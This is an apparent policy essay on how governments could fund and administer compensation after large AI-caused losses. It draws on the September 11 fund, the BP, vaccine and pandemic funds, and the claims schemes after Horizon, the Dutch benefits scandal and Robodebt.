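AI could also make governments richer. If it added one percentage point to American growth and interest rates did not change, the government could run a deficit about $300 billion a year larger without raising its debt ratio. That would more than cover the extra effort after the $10 trillion loss. But a country that had just suffered such a loss might restrict AI, and investors might stop paying for data centres. The government would then lose the growth it was counting on.

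### Many countries borrowing at once

If one model's failure hit dozens of countries, they would all try to borrow from the same lenders in the same month. American borrowing alone raises interest rates elsewhere. The IMF found that when the Treasury sells more bonds than investors expected, each rise of 0.01 percentage points in American rates raises ten-year rates abroad by 0.008 to 0.009 percentage points.

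In the $10 trillion case, American rates would rise by about 0.63 percentage points. Rates elsewhere would rise by about 0.5 points, which would eventually cost Spain about $10 billion a year even if nobody in Spain had been hurt. These figures extrapolate far beyond the ordinary bond auctions on which the estimate is based, but the direction seems right. Poor countries, which depend more on foreign lenders, would suffer most and might need emergency finance.

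### Borrowing without a payment system

A government also needs working computers to borrow. It sells bonds electronically, collects the money through banks and uses much of it to repay bonds that fall due the same week. An attack that disabled payment systems could leave a solvent government short of cash.

The Treasury market has had smaller disruptions before. The Treasury cancelled an auction on September 11, 2001, and trading in its bonds stopped for two days. In November 2023, a criminal cyberattack left the American brokerage arm of ICBC, a Chinese state bank, unable to settle its Treasury trades normally. The brokerage temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9 billion, and staff sent trading details around Manhattan on a USB stick.

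The Treasury has aimed since 2015 to keep enough cash to cover about a week of payments. That would give some protection against an outage like the one in the 2026 terrorism scenario, in which cloud services return within a week. In a longer outage, the Treasury would depend on the Federal Reserve, which could help only if its own systems still worked.

### What central-bank money can and cannot do

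A central bank can create money in its own currency without limit. It can therefore stop a panic that has little to do with a government's long-term finances, as the Bank of England did in 2022. The day after the September 11 attacks, the Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion, roughly 200 times the usual amount, so that payments delayed by the attacks did not cause failures elsewhere. A government that borrows in its own currency never has to default for lack of cash if its central bank is willing to buy its bonds.

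New money can also replace lost income when the goods are still there. If hotels are empty because people are afraid to travel, paying their staff with new money takes very few resources from the rest of the economy, since the rooms and workers are idle.

Creating money cannot replace goods that no longer exist. Suppose an economy has 100 loaves of bread and $100 to spend on them, so each loaf costs $1. A disaster destroys ten loaves and leaves some people with nothing. The central bank creates $10 and gives it to them. There is now $110 to spend on 90 loaves, so the price rises to $1.22. The victims can buy about eight loaves, and everyone else gets about 82 instead of the 90 they would have had without the payment. The payment therefore works like a tax on everyone who held money.

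The same logic holds for a country that has lost power stations or nurses. Rodrigo Valdés, who runs the IMF's fiscal department, said of energy shortages, "If demand does not adjust when supply falls, prices will force the adjustment" (2026). He recommended temporary help for only those who need it most. That advice fits emergency relief better than full damages for everyone who lost money.

Savers paid some of the Covid-19 bill in this way. American consumer prices were rising by 9% a year in June 2022. Inflation and the economic recovery brought the country's gross debt down from 133% of GDP in 2020 to 119% in 2022, although the government had repaid nothing. People who had bought ten-year bonds at 0.9% bore a large share of that cost. Lenders who remember this may demand higher rates next time.

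Money created by the central bank also costs the government. A central bank buys bonds by crediting banks with deposits, and it pays interest on those deposits. If the Federal Reserve bought $3 trillion of bonds after a disaster and paid 3.5% interest, it would owe banks $105 billion a year. It would also have replaced long-term, fixed-rate debt with debt whose cost rises whenever it raises rates to fight inflation. Politicians would then want it to keep rates low, and the IMF warns that even the appearance of political pressure on a central bank can make investors demand higher interest on long-term bonds.

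Spain and Estonia cannot create money, because they use the euro. In July 2012 Spain had to pay more than 7% to borrow for ten years, while Britain, which had a similar debt ratio but its own central bank, paid less than 2%. Spanish rates fell after the European Central Bank promised to do whatever it took to save the euro, and the bank now has programmes for buying the bonds of euro countries in trouble. But these programmes come with conditions, and the bank would decide whether Estonia's response to a disaster met them.

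## Compensation funds and how they set awards

Once a government has borrowed the money, it has to decide how much each victim gets. Governments have sometimes given that job to a compensation fund, which pays victims under set rules outside the courts. The most generous large example is the fund Congress created eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### One award, step by step

The September 11 fund paid people who suffered physical injuries at the crash sites and the families of those who died. Congress put one official in charge of every award, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, and allowed no appeal to a court. For a death, Feinberg's office used this formula:

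Award = lost earnings + $250,000 + $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant − insurance and other benefits

If one of the dead was a 40-year-old electrician from New York who earned $70,000 a year and left a spouse and two children, aged eight and ten, the fund would have estimated the lost earnings using the tables in the Justice Department's *Victim Compensation Fund Frequently Asked Questions* (2004). Taxes reduce the $70,000 to about $57,100, and a standard allowance for pension and health benefits raises it to $62,300. The formula then takes off 3% for the risk of unemployment and 8.9% for what the electrician would have spent on personal needs, which leaves the family about $55,000 for the first year.

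The tables give a 40-year-old about 21 more years of work. They add yearly raises that start at 5.4% and fall to 3% from age 52. They discount each future year's income by 3.9% a year, because the family could invest a payment made today. The raises and the discount nearly cancel out. The electrician's personal share rises to 17.4% once both children are grown. The total comes to about $1.1 million.

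| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost earnings | $1,100,000 |
| The victim's suffering | $250,000 |
| Spouse and two children | $300,000 |
| Life insurance (assumed) | −$250,000 |
| Children's Social Security benefits (assumed) | −$150,000 |
| Award, free of income tax | $1,250,000 |

The Justice Department's *Explanation of Economic Loss Calculation for Military Victims* (2002) gives a similar example of a married service member aged 33 with two children and $54,210 a year in pay and allowances. The award was $1,791,987, which was higher than the electrician's despite the lower pay, mainly because the service member was younger and lost a military pension.

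The standard formula ignored any income above $231,000 a year, the 98th percentile of American earnings. It therefore counted the same income for a trader who made $1 million as for a lawyer who made $231,000. Families could ask for a hearing and argue that their case was exceptional, so the limit was not absolute. According to the Justice Department's *Award Payment Statistics* (2005), awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million. For a child who died, the office assumed the average American wage, which gave about $803,000 before deductions.

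Officials awarded the same $250,000 for each victim's suffering because they could not say that one victim had suffered more than another. They based the amount on the benefits that the government already paid when police officers or soldiers died on duty.

The deduction for insurance caused some of the most bitter arguments. Families who had paid for life insurance complained that the fund was penalising them for planning ahead. *Final Report of the Special Master* (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, 2004) calculates that deductions cut total awards by 29%, saving taxpayers $2.9 billion. The deductions also narrowed the gap between awards to rich and poor families. In a sample of 200 claims, families of victims who had earned under $25,000 received an average of about $127,000 in life insurance, compared with about $994,000 for families of victims who had earned between $200,000 and $500,000.

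### Giving up the right to sue

Anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue over the attacks, except to sue the terrorists and their accomplices. In return, claimants did not have to prove that an airline or anyone else had been careless.

Suing was not very attractive anyway, because the law that created the fund also limited the airlines' liability to their insurance, and families who sued would have had to share that insurance with the owners of destroyed buildings. Congress believed the airlines were close to bankruptcy and might be unable to pay court judgments, according to the Justice Department's *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (2002).

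Ninety-seven percent of the bereaved families joined the fund. By the time it closed in 2004, it had paid $7.05 billion on 5,560 claims, 2,880 for deaths and 2,680 for injuries. The average award for a death was $2.08 million and the median was $1.68 million. Injured people received nearly $400,000 on average.

Feinberg calls the fund an unqualified success. The high participation rate is good evidence that families preferred the fund to a lawsuit, but weaker evidence that they thought the awards were fair, because Congress had made lawsuits less valuable at the same time. Fewer than a hundred families sued, and most of those had settled by 2009 for a total of around $500 million, or roughly $5 million each. Some of the victims in those cases had earned very high incomes, so their families had the most to gain by refusing an award set by the formula.

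### When the money ran short

The first fund covered injuries from the day of the attacks and the next few days. In the following years, thousands of people who had breathed the dust developed cancer or lung disease. Congress reopened the fund in 2011, but this time with a budget of about $2.8 billion. That year, the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund warned claimants that "awards may be reduced", depending on how many people were likely to claim.

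Congress added $4.6 billion in 2015, but that was still not enough. In February 2019 the fund's head, Rupa Bhattacharyya, announced that claims already waiting would receive half their normal value and later claims only 30%. If two people had the same cancer and claims normally worth $200,000, the one who filed in January would get $100,000 and the one who filed in March would get $60,000.

The cuts caused an outcry. Luis Alvarez, a retired New York detective, asked Congress for more money for the fund in June and died of cancer later that month. In July, Congress paid back what people had lost through the cuts. It also removed the limit on total benefits, and people can now file claims until October 2090, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*.

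By July 31, 2026, the reopened September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had received 111,443 claims and awarded $18.38 billion (*VCF Program Statistics*, 2026), or about $240,000 for each person with an award. New claims are still increasing, from about 700 a month in 2024 to 900 a month in 2025. The fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) estimates that more than 400,000 people may have been exposed to toxins in the New York area alone.

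The two funds have now awarded about $25.4 billion, and the first fund's awards for deaths make up less than a quarter of that. A government that estimated its bill by counting the dead in the weeks after a disaster could therefore greatly underestimate it. The risk of this would be greatest after the release of a pathogen or a poison, because illness among survivors can take decades to appear.

A fund with a limited budget could instead pay everyone the same fraction of what they are owed. The United States has a separate fund for people who have won court judgments against states that sponsor terrorism. *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks*, from the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, explains that this fund was designed to pay each claimant an equal percentage whenever money arrived. In 2026 it is distributing $2.825 billion to nearly 22,000 victims,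 according to JNS's *Justice Dept announces $2.8 billion for victims of state-sponsored terror*. Claimants share the shortage evenly, but they cannot know whether or when they will get the rest.

### BP's fund for the Gulf Coast

After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, BP agreed with the White House to set aside $20 billion for claims. It hired Feinberg to run the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, which opened that August. Most claimants had lost income, including fishermen who could not fish and hotels that had lost guests.

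For the first few months, the facility made emergency payments and let people keep the right to sue. It then offered two options, both of which required a promise not to sue BP. Individuals could take $5,000 and businesses $25,000 at once, with little further proof. Anyone who wanted more could document their losses and ask for a full settlement, which for most people came to about twice what they had lost in 2010. A deckhand who lost $20,000 that year might settle for $40,000, minus any emergency payments.

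The facility paid about $6.2 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses in a year and a half, an average of $28,000. A court-supervised settlement replaced it in 2012. Its strength was speed, but BP was paying Feinberg's firm, and in 2011 a federal judge ordered Feinberg to stop describing himself as completely independent of the company.

This is the most relevant model for the $10 billion loss, which involves no deaths. It depends on a company that can pay and expects to stay in business, and so gains from settling. A small AI developer would have no reason to offer $5,000 each to thousands of people when it could go bankrupt instead.

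### A tax on vaccines

In the 1980s, lawsuits over alleged vaccine injuries were driving manufacturers out of the American market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. A tax on vaccines funds the program. The rate is 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

Claimants must go to this programme before they can sue a manufacturer. The programme presumes that the vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear soon after a dose. It pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain. It pays the family $250,000 for a death. Congress has never raised either amount, and inflation since 1986 has cut their value by about two-thirds.

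By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion to about 12,000 people, and its trust fund still held more than $4 billion. That is comfortably enough for rare injuries that occur at a steady rate, but after a disaster $4 billion would cover fewer than 2,000 deaths at the average September 11 award.

### Pandemic products

People seriously injured by drugs, vaccines or devices that the government authorises in an emergency can apply to a different programme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which relies on money from Congress. Under a 2005 law, the health secretary can protect the companies that make and distribute these products from almost all lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct.

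Its rules are much stricter. Claimants have one year from the date they used the product to file. The programme pays nothing for pain or for lawyers, counts at most $50,000 a year of lost income, and pays only what other insurance does not. Claimants cannot appeal to a court.

By mid-2025 people had filed about 14,000 claims, nearly all over Covid-19 products, and fewer than 100 had received any money. By mid-2024 officials had decided only about a quarter of the claims, and had found about 3% of the decided claims eligible. Some of the rejected claims were filed too late or lacked medical records, and many probably concerned illnesses that the product did not cause. The programme was slow and hard to use, but the low number of payments does not prove that it turned away thousands of genuine victims.

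| Fund | Source of money | Payment for a death | Claimants paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001–2004 | Taxpayers, without limit | $2.08 million on average | 5,560 | $7.05 billion |
| Gulf Coast, 2010–2012 | BP | Mostly lost income, not deaths | About 220,000 | About $6.2 billion |
| Vaccine injuries, since 1988 | Tax on each dose | $250,000 | About 12,000 by 2025 | Over $5 billion |
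| Pandemic products, since 2010 | Congress | About $370,000 in 2021 | Under 100 by mid-2025 | About $6.5 million by mid-2024 |

The pandemic programme's rules set a higher payment for a death than the vaccine programme's do, but for most families the chance of receiving any payment matters more than the difference in amount.

### Why some victims get more than others

Public sympathy is the most obvious explanation for why the victims of September 11 were paid so much more than those of other attacks. The families of the 168 people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing got no comparable fund. Feinberg thinks that only the whole nation's reaction to September 11 can justify the difference. He does not accept that the victims were more deserving. He also does not accept that protecting the airlines justifies the fund, because Congress could have limited their liability without compensating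 anybody.

The airlines' role in what happened was larger than that, though the point about what Congress was free to do is fair. The Oklahoma City bombing also horrified the country, but no industry was asking for urgent protection from lawsuits afterward. The September 11 fund was part of a law to rescue the airlines, and it is hard to believe that Congress would otherwise have written such a generous fund in eleven days. Vaccine manufacturers and BP also wanted protection from lawsuits, and in each case the victims got a fund in return.

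The makers of pandemic products also got protection, but Congress granted it in 2005, long before there were any Covid-19 victims. When those victims came forward, the companies had no further protection to ask for. If legislators gave AI developers immunity before a disaster, as the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would partly have done, victims could likewise lose their best bargaining position before anyone knew who they were.

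The number of victims also affects the size of awards. The first September 11 fund cost less than 0.1% of one year's American output, so Congress could leave its budget uncapped. Covid-19 killed more than 1.1 million Americans, and the federal government offered their families up to $9,000 for each funeral.

An open budget helps most when nobody knows how many people will claim. Under the limited budget of 2011, a victim's payment could depend on when they filed, and this ended only after a public campaign by firefighters, police officers and people who had worked in the ruins. Victims of a faulty payment system, scattered across the country and each owed a few thousand dollars, would find it harder to organise such a campaign.

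### The formula after a larger disaster

The table applies the September 11 fund's average award to the deaths in the four illustrative losses and compares the result with flat payments. That average was $2.08 million, or roughly $3.6 million in today's money.

| Illustrative loss | Deaths | Flat $250,000 | Flat $1 million | September 11 average | The same average in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
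| $10 billion | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $100 billion | 3,000 | $0.75 billion | $3 billion | $6.2 billion | $11 billion |
| $1 trillion | 50,000 | $12.5 billion | $50 billion | $104 billion | $180 billion |
| $10 trillion | 500,000 | $125 billion | $500 billion | $1.04 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

The United States could borrow any of these amounts, according to the earlier estimates of its debt limit. Even $1.8 trillion is less than a fifth of the largest loss. But the table leaves out the injured, who received about 15% of what the first fund paid and nearly all of what the reopened fund has paid since.

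The bill would also depend on who died. Many of the people in the World Trade Center were well paid and in the middle of their careers. The formula gave much less for retired people, because they had few earnings to lose. The minimum award, before deductions, was $300,000 for a single person and $500,000 for someone with a spouse or dependants. If a pathogen killed 500,000 people and nearly all of them were retired, awards close to those minimums would cost between $150 billion and $250 billion, not $1 trillion.

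Legislators would find that saving hard to defend, because the same formula would value a retired teacher's life at a fraction of a young banker's, and the dead would include hundreds of thousands of retired people.

### Feinberg's doubts

Unequal awards caused trouble even with fewer than 3,000 deaths. Feinberg recalls firefighters' widows asking, "Why am I receiving less money than the stockbroker's widow?" One member of the public wrote to the Justice Department that "rich people do not deserve more because they are rich", while others argued that the limit on income cheated the most successful victims.

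After running the fund for almost three years, Feinberg concluded that it might be better to pay every family the same amount. Officials would only have to decide who was eligible, which would be quicker, and families would have less reason to resent one another. He expected Congress to choose a modest amount, such as the $250,000 paid for police officers and firefighters who died on duty. He thought families should keep the right to sue in that case. If Congress wanted them to give it up, the payment would have to be high enough to be a fair exchange.

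The law professor Anthony Sebok disagrees, arguing in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups* (2004) that equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful. He has a strong case if success means keeping families out of court. A flat $250,000 would have been a poor offer to a family that could expect millions from a lawsuit. A flat $2.08 million would have kept more families out of court for the same total cost as the individual awards, but taxpayers would have paid many low earners' families far more than those families had lost in income.

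Sebok's objection would be much weaker after a very large AI disaster. If the developer could pay only 10% of its victims' losses, as estimated earlier for a rich developer and the $1 trillion loss, few families would have a lawsuit worth millions. Congress would not need to match what a court might award, and a flat payment would be a better offer than it was in 2001. The main drawback is that the same cheque helps a household with savings much more than one that depended entirely on the dead person's wages. Extra money for each child would partly correct this without requiring an estimate of future earnings.

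Feinberg and colleagues also advise against passing a law now to compensate the victims of future attacks. Feinberg doubts that Congress would pass one, and thinks only the kind of national grief that produced the September 11 fund could justify another. He may be right about Congress, but a time of grief is a bad time to set a budget, and a generous formula written in two weeks becomes far more expensive when 50,000 people have died. A law passed beforehand could at least fix the payment for a death and settle what happens if the money runs out, a question Congress did not answer for September 11 victims until 2019.

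## Proving, checking and paying claims

Once a government has borrowed the money and set the size of the awards, officials must find the victims, establish what harmed them, value each loss, reject false claims, send the money and hear appeals. Suppose a faulty AI model stops card payments for ten days and a café owner claims $10,000 in lost income. Officials must check that the café was open, that the outage rather than another problem kept customers away, and that the café would have earned $10,000 more without the outage. The $10 billion loss could consist of a million claims like this one.

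Britain, the Netherlands and Australia have all had to compensate thousands of people after officials trusted a computer system and wrongly accused them of owing money. The software was much simpler than today's AI, but handling claims for an AI-caused loss would be similar.

### Britain's Post Office

From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, which showed money missing from branches when none was. The Post Office made the people who ran those branches repay the supposed shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds of them. The High Court ruled in 2019 that the software was faulty, and the Post Office opened its main compensation scheme in May 2020.

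The Post Office expected a few hundred claims to the Horizon Shortfall Scheme. By the November 2020 deadline it had received about 12 times as many and could not afford to pay them, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *The Horizon Shortfall Scheme*. Nobody had settled whether the Post Office or the government would fund the scheme, so claimants received no offers until ministers agreed to pay in March 2021. A draft briefing published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) mentions Treasury cover for a possible cost of £285 million. The government now expects to pay £1.8 billion through this and several smaller Horizon schemes.

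In the scheme for people who had sued the Post Office, a fully assessed claim took an average of 521 working days from registration to final payment, and 147 from the complete application, according to the National Audit Office's *Government’s compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026). Gathering evidence took up most of the wait. Some claimants had to document losses from more than 25 years earlier, and officials had underestimated how long the Post Office would take to supply its own records.

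In 2024 the government began offering these claimants and those in the main scheme a flat £75,000 if they could prove who they were and that they qualified. The Post Office also wrote to people who might be eligible. Claims to the main scheme nearly tripled between October 2024 and January 2026, and flat payments arrived in less than half the time. But fully assessed awards in that scheme averaged £58,000, so many people got more than an assessor would have given them. The government also spent about £120 million topping up payments to claimants who had already settled for less.

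Low first offers create extra work too. In the scheme for people who had sued, 43% of those who settled had first challenged an offer. Claimants' groups told the auditors that, across the schemes, some people who successfully challenged an offer received ten times the original amount.

By June 2026 the Post Office and the government had spent £126.1 million on lawyers to run the Horizon redress schemes and another £56.5 million on claimants' lawyers and experts, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). Together these costs equal 11% of what victims received, not counting officials' salaries. The lawyers who ran the schemes cost about £9,500 for each person paid. In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment towards the bill, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end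 of the year*.

### The Dutch childcare scandal

For more than a decade the Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as benefit cheats, and made many repay their entire childcare benefit over small mistakes. From 2013 it chose whom to investigate using an algorithm that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Ministers set aside about €500 million in 2020, and that December they promised at least €30,000 to every wronged parent after only a light check. About 69,000 parents applied, and officials recognised more than 40,000 of them. Sources close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents did not qualify, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). At €30,000 each, the mistaken payments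 came to at least €600 million, which the finance ministry does not intend to reclaim. These payments also delayed help for the real victims, and senior officials had ignored internal warnings about the problem.

Britain's £75,000 payment closed the claim, but the Dutch €30,000 was a minimum, so parents who had lost more could ask for a full assessment. One foundation that handles these further claims was settling about 300 a month in September 2026, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). It would have to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. Parents were waiting 180 days for the foundation to open their files, according to Moinat's question to ministers, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

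The budget is now heading towards €12 billion, and thousands of objections are still undecided (NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*). That comes to almost €300,000 for each recognised parent, though the budget also pays for cancelled debts, money for the children, help from town councils and the staff who run the scheme. The number of victims may grow again. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one of these parents, according to questions to the government by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

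### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The system, known as Robodebt, divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claimed benefits for six months while unemployed. The system would treat the student as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those on benefits, and demand money back.

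The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It conceded a test case in November 2019, and in May 2020 it promised refunds of A$721 million. The refunds began that July and had reached most people by the end of the year. People did not have to prove what they were owed, because the welfare agency already had a record of every debt and repayment.

Compensation for the distress took far longer than repayment of the money taken, because people had to sue for it. A first settlement of A$112 million, paid in 2022, gave victims less than A$300 each on average. In 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more, after a public inquiry had exposed how officials ignored legal advice. It also agreed to spend up to A$60 million, equal to about 13% of that sum, on distributing the money.

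| | Horizon | Dutch benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Over 13,300 paid by July 2026 | Over 40,000 recognised, perhaps half wrongly | About 433,000 |
| First budget | Perhaps £285 million | About €500 million | A$721 million |
| Latest cost | £1.8 billion | Nearly €12 billion | About A$1.3 billion, plus cancelled debts |
| Time to payment | 95 working days for a flat sum and 247 for a full assessment, in the main scheme | Months for many flat sums, over six years for some full claims | Months for refunds, years for compensation |
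| Running costs | At least 11% of payments | Part of the €12 billion | Up to 13% of the 2025 settlement |

### Paying first and checking later

The United States approved aid much faster during the pandemic. In April 2020 the Small Business Administration and the banks approved about $342 billion of forgivable loans in two weeks. Congress also extended unemployment benefits to self-employed people, who at first only had to certify that they had lost work.

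In 2023 the Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11% to 15% of the total. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found signs of fraud in more than $200 billion of pandemic business aid, about 17% of the total. The Small Business Administration thought a closer review would clear most of those loans and put likely fraud at $36 billion. It said most of that fraud dated from the first nine months, before it tightened its checks.

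The tax authorities did better with relief cheques, sending about 130 million in roughly a month using names and bank details they already had. About 1.1 million early payments, less than 1%, went to dead people. A government can pay quickly and accurately when it already knows who should get the money, as Australia did with its refunds, but it runs into trouble when people it doesn't know have to tell it who they are and what they lost.

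Some fraud may still be worth accepting. If a fund spent $12,500 assessing each claim, roughly what lawyers cost per person under Horizon, and 15% of claims were false, then:

Break-even payment = $12,500 ÷ 0.15 = $83,000

Fully assessing every claim below $83,000 costs more than the fraud it prevents, even if it catches every cheat. The café owner's $10,000 is well below that threshold, and a September 11 award of $2 million is well above it. This calculation overstates the case for paying without assessment, because more criminals would apply once they learned that nobody was checking claims. Cheap identity checks would stop many of them without an assessment of the loss.

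### Proving that an AI system did it

Horizon's victims knew which software had harmed them, and the institutions that wronged them held most of the records. Victims of an AI disaster could have neither advantage.

The best evidence of what an AI system did is its log, the record of what it received and how it responded. Companies delete logs to save money or protect privacy. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but many victims take longer than that to find a lawyer. Even a complete log may not settle a claim, because a model can answer the same question differently when tested again, and the developer may have replaced it by then.

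If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer has no record of what they did. Investigators might find the malware but be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it, or which model. They may never find the attackers, or may take years to identify them, as the FBI did with the anthrax letters.

Several systems can also cause harm together. For example, a supplier's AI agent might cancel an order by mistake, a hospital's scheduling agent might respond by postponing 300 operations, and a third company's system might then drop those patients from the waiting list. If any one of these errors had been avoided, nobody would have missed an operation. A court could blame all three organizations, or decide that none of them should have foreseen what the others' software would do.

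Some victims could never prove their own case, however good the evidence. Suppose 1,000 patients a year normally suffer a certain complication, and the number rises to 1,500 after hospitals adopt a faulty diagnostic tool.

Chance that the tool harmed a particular patient = 500 ÷ 1,500 = 33%

Courts usually require each claimant to show that the alleged cause more likely than not harmed them. All 1,500 patients could therefore lose, even though the tool harmed about 500 of them.

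### Presumptions, maps and samples

A government can avoid this by presuming the cause, as the American vaccine programme does. If it presumed that the tool had harmed all 1,500 patients, it would pay three times the damage. Paying each patient a third of the full award would make the total right but leave the 500 real victims two-thirds short.

The EU has moved some way in this direction with new product liability rules, which cover software sold after December 9, 2026. Courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The rules leave out open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so they may not help someone harmed by a freely downloaded model. Only individuals can claim under them, so the café would have to seek compensation another way if its owner had set it up as a company.

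For claims of £8,000 or less, the Post Office went further and assumed that the shortfall had existed. It paid these claims fairly promptly, in 2021 and 2022.

States could also pay by place and date. The United States pays a flat sum, now $100,000, to people who lived in certain areas downwind of its nuclear tests during a set period and later developed a listed cancer. They need not show that radiation caused the cancer. A similar rule could cover every café with a card terminal in the area of an outage. Officials would settle the cause once for the whole event, and a million claimants would only have to show that they were there. After the release of an engineered virus, officials could pay the sick without first deciding whether an AI model had helped design it.

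This works badly when the harm has no boundary. If a defect made loan software slightly too strict for three years, no map would show who was harmed, and the victims would be mixed in with people whom any lender would have refused.

Sampling suits large numbers of similar claims. In a lawsuit over torture and killings under the Philippine ruler Ferdinand Marcos, an American court examined 137 of 9,541 claims and used the results to set damages for all of them. An appeals court accepted this in 1996. Two years later another appeals court rejected a similar plan for asbestos victims, partly because the defendants had a right to a jury decision in each case. A government that pays voluntarily wouldn't face that objection. The UN used sampling for some of the claims it handled over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

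Suppose officials assess 400 of 100,000 outage claims, and the losses vary about as much as their average. The margin of error on the average loss is then:

1.96 ÷ √400 = 9.8%

The fund would probably get its total bill right to within 10% after 0.4% of the work. But it would pay the same amount to a café that lost $2,000 and one that lost $30,000. Sorting the claims by type of business and size before drawing the sample would reduce this problem.

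### Handling one million claims

The Horizon schemes had paid over 3,800 people by January 3, 2025 (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 3 January 2025*, 2025) and over 13,300 by July 31, 2026 (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). That is about 500 more people a month, during the schemes' fast period. The table applies that rate and others to one million claims.

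| Scheme | People or claims a month | Time for one million |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch foundation, full damages | 300 | 278 years |
| Horizon, since 2025 | 500 | 167 years |
| BP's Gulf Coast fund | About 12,000 | 7 years |
| American veterans' toxic-exposure claims | About 50,000 | Under 2 years |
| Robodebt refunds | About 60,000 | About 17 months |

A government facing a million claims would hire more people, so the top two rows are not predictions. Horizon's legal costs give a rough idea of how many people it would need. At £200 an hour, £9,500 per claim pays for about 48 hours of work, so a million claims would take about 30,000 years of full-time work. That would occupy 10,000 people for three years and cost around $12.5 billion, more than the $10 billion loss itself.

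The veterans' figures are more encouraging. In 2022 Congress told the Department of Veterans Affairs to presume that toxic exposures had caused a long list of illnesses in people who had served in certain places. The department approved more than a million claims under the new law in less than two years. Its benefits arm has roughly 30,000 staff and decided about 2.5 million disability and pension claims in 2024, or about 80 per employee. At that rate, about 4,000 people could decide a million claims in three years. But these staff were experienced, and the government already held many of the medical and service records.

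New schemes seldom start with experienced staff. Britain's scheme for Windrush victims, legal residents whom the Home Office had wrongly treated as undocumented immigrants, opened with too few caseworkers and soon had a backlog. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government compensation schemes* (2026) recommends that the British government plan an independent body to design and run future schemes. The Horizon inquiry and the National Audit Office had already asked for a permanent one. Cabinet Office officials reply that one organisation might struggle to build schemes that suit very different victims. That seems a weak reason to start from nothing each time, because schemes need much the same identity checks, payment systems and trained caseworkers whatever the harm. Ministers promised an answer by summer 2026 and missed that date.

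A scheme's independence also affects how many people claim. The Home Office received far fewer Windrush claims than expected in the first year, partly because some victims feared that applying would lead to deportation. In the committee's survey of people who had used compensation schemes, 76% found the process distressing or retraumatising. Victims would probably feel the same distrust towards a fund run by the AI developer responsible for their losses.

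Appeals could take as much work as the first decisions. In the scheme for people who had sued the Post Office, 43% of claimants challenged their offers. At that rate, a million claimants would leave officials with 430,000 disputes to settle. A flat sum that people could accept or refuse but not negotiate would avoid most of them.

### Using AI to handle the claims

There is some evidence that AI tools can speed up simple claims. The insurer Allianz reported in 2025 that AI agents in Australia had cut processing time by 80% for spoiled-food claims under A$500. A person still approved every payment. Many outage claims would also involve a fixed event, a short list of documents and a small sum.

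There is little evidence on harder claims. AI could plausibly summarise medical records or draft a calculation of lost earnings, the kind of work that made Horizon so expensive. But much of the delay came from waiting for someone else to find old documents, which faster reading does not shorten. Some of the longest claims were slow because victims found the process too painful and asked officials to pause.

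Australia's Robodebt scheme issued debt notices automatically and left people to prove them wrong. A compensation fund could put the burden of errors on the state instead, by letting software approve small claims but leaving any refusal to a person. Mistakes would then mostly cost the state money, and honest claimants would not have to contest a refusal made by software. Dishonest claimants can use AI to forge thousands of invoices and medical letters, so the fund would do better to check claims against tax and bank records than to trust uploaded documents.

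## Victims in other countries

Governments created most of the funds described so far for people harmed within their borders. A very large AI failure could do most of its damage outside the developer's home country, because a few American and Chinese companies supply models to much of the world. In the payment-system attack that Lloyd's modelled, about $2.4 trillion of the $3.5 trillion average loss falls outside the United States.

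Responsibility is also harder to assign across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything.

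### Suing a foreign government or company

Suppose a defect in an American model shuts down mobile payments in Malawi and costs the country $1.2 billion, roughly 10% of its yearly income. Malawian courts could not normally hear a lawsuit against the American government, because international law makes states largely immune from each other's courts. In American courts, people can sue the government over some kinds of official negligence, but not for injuries they suffer abroad.

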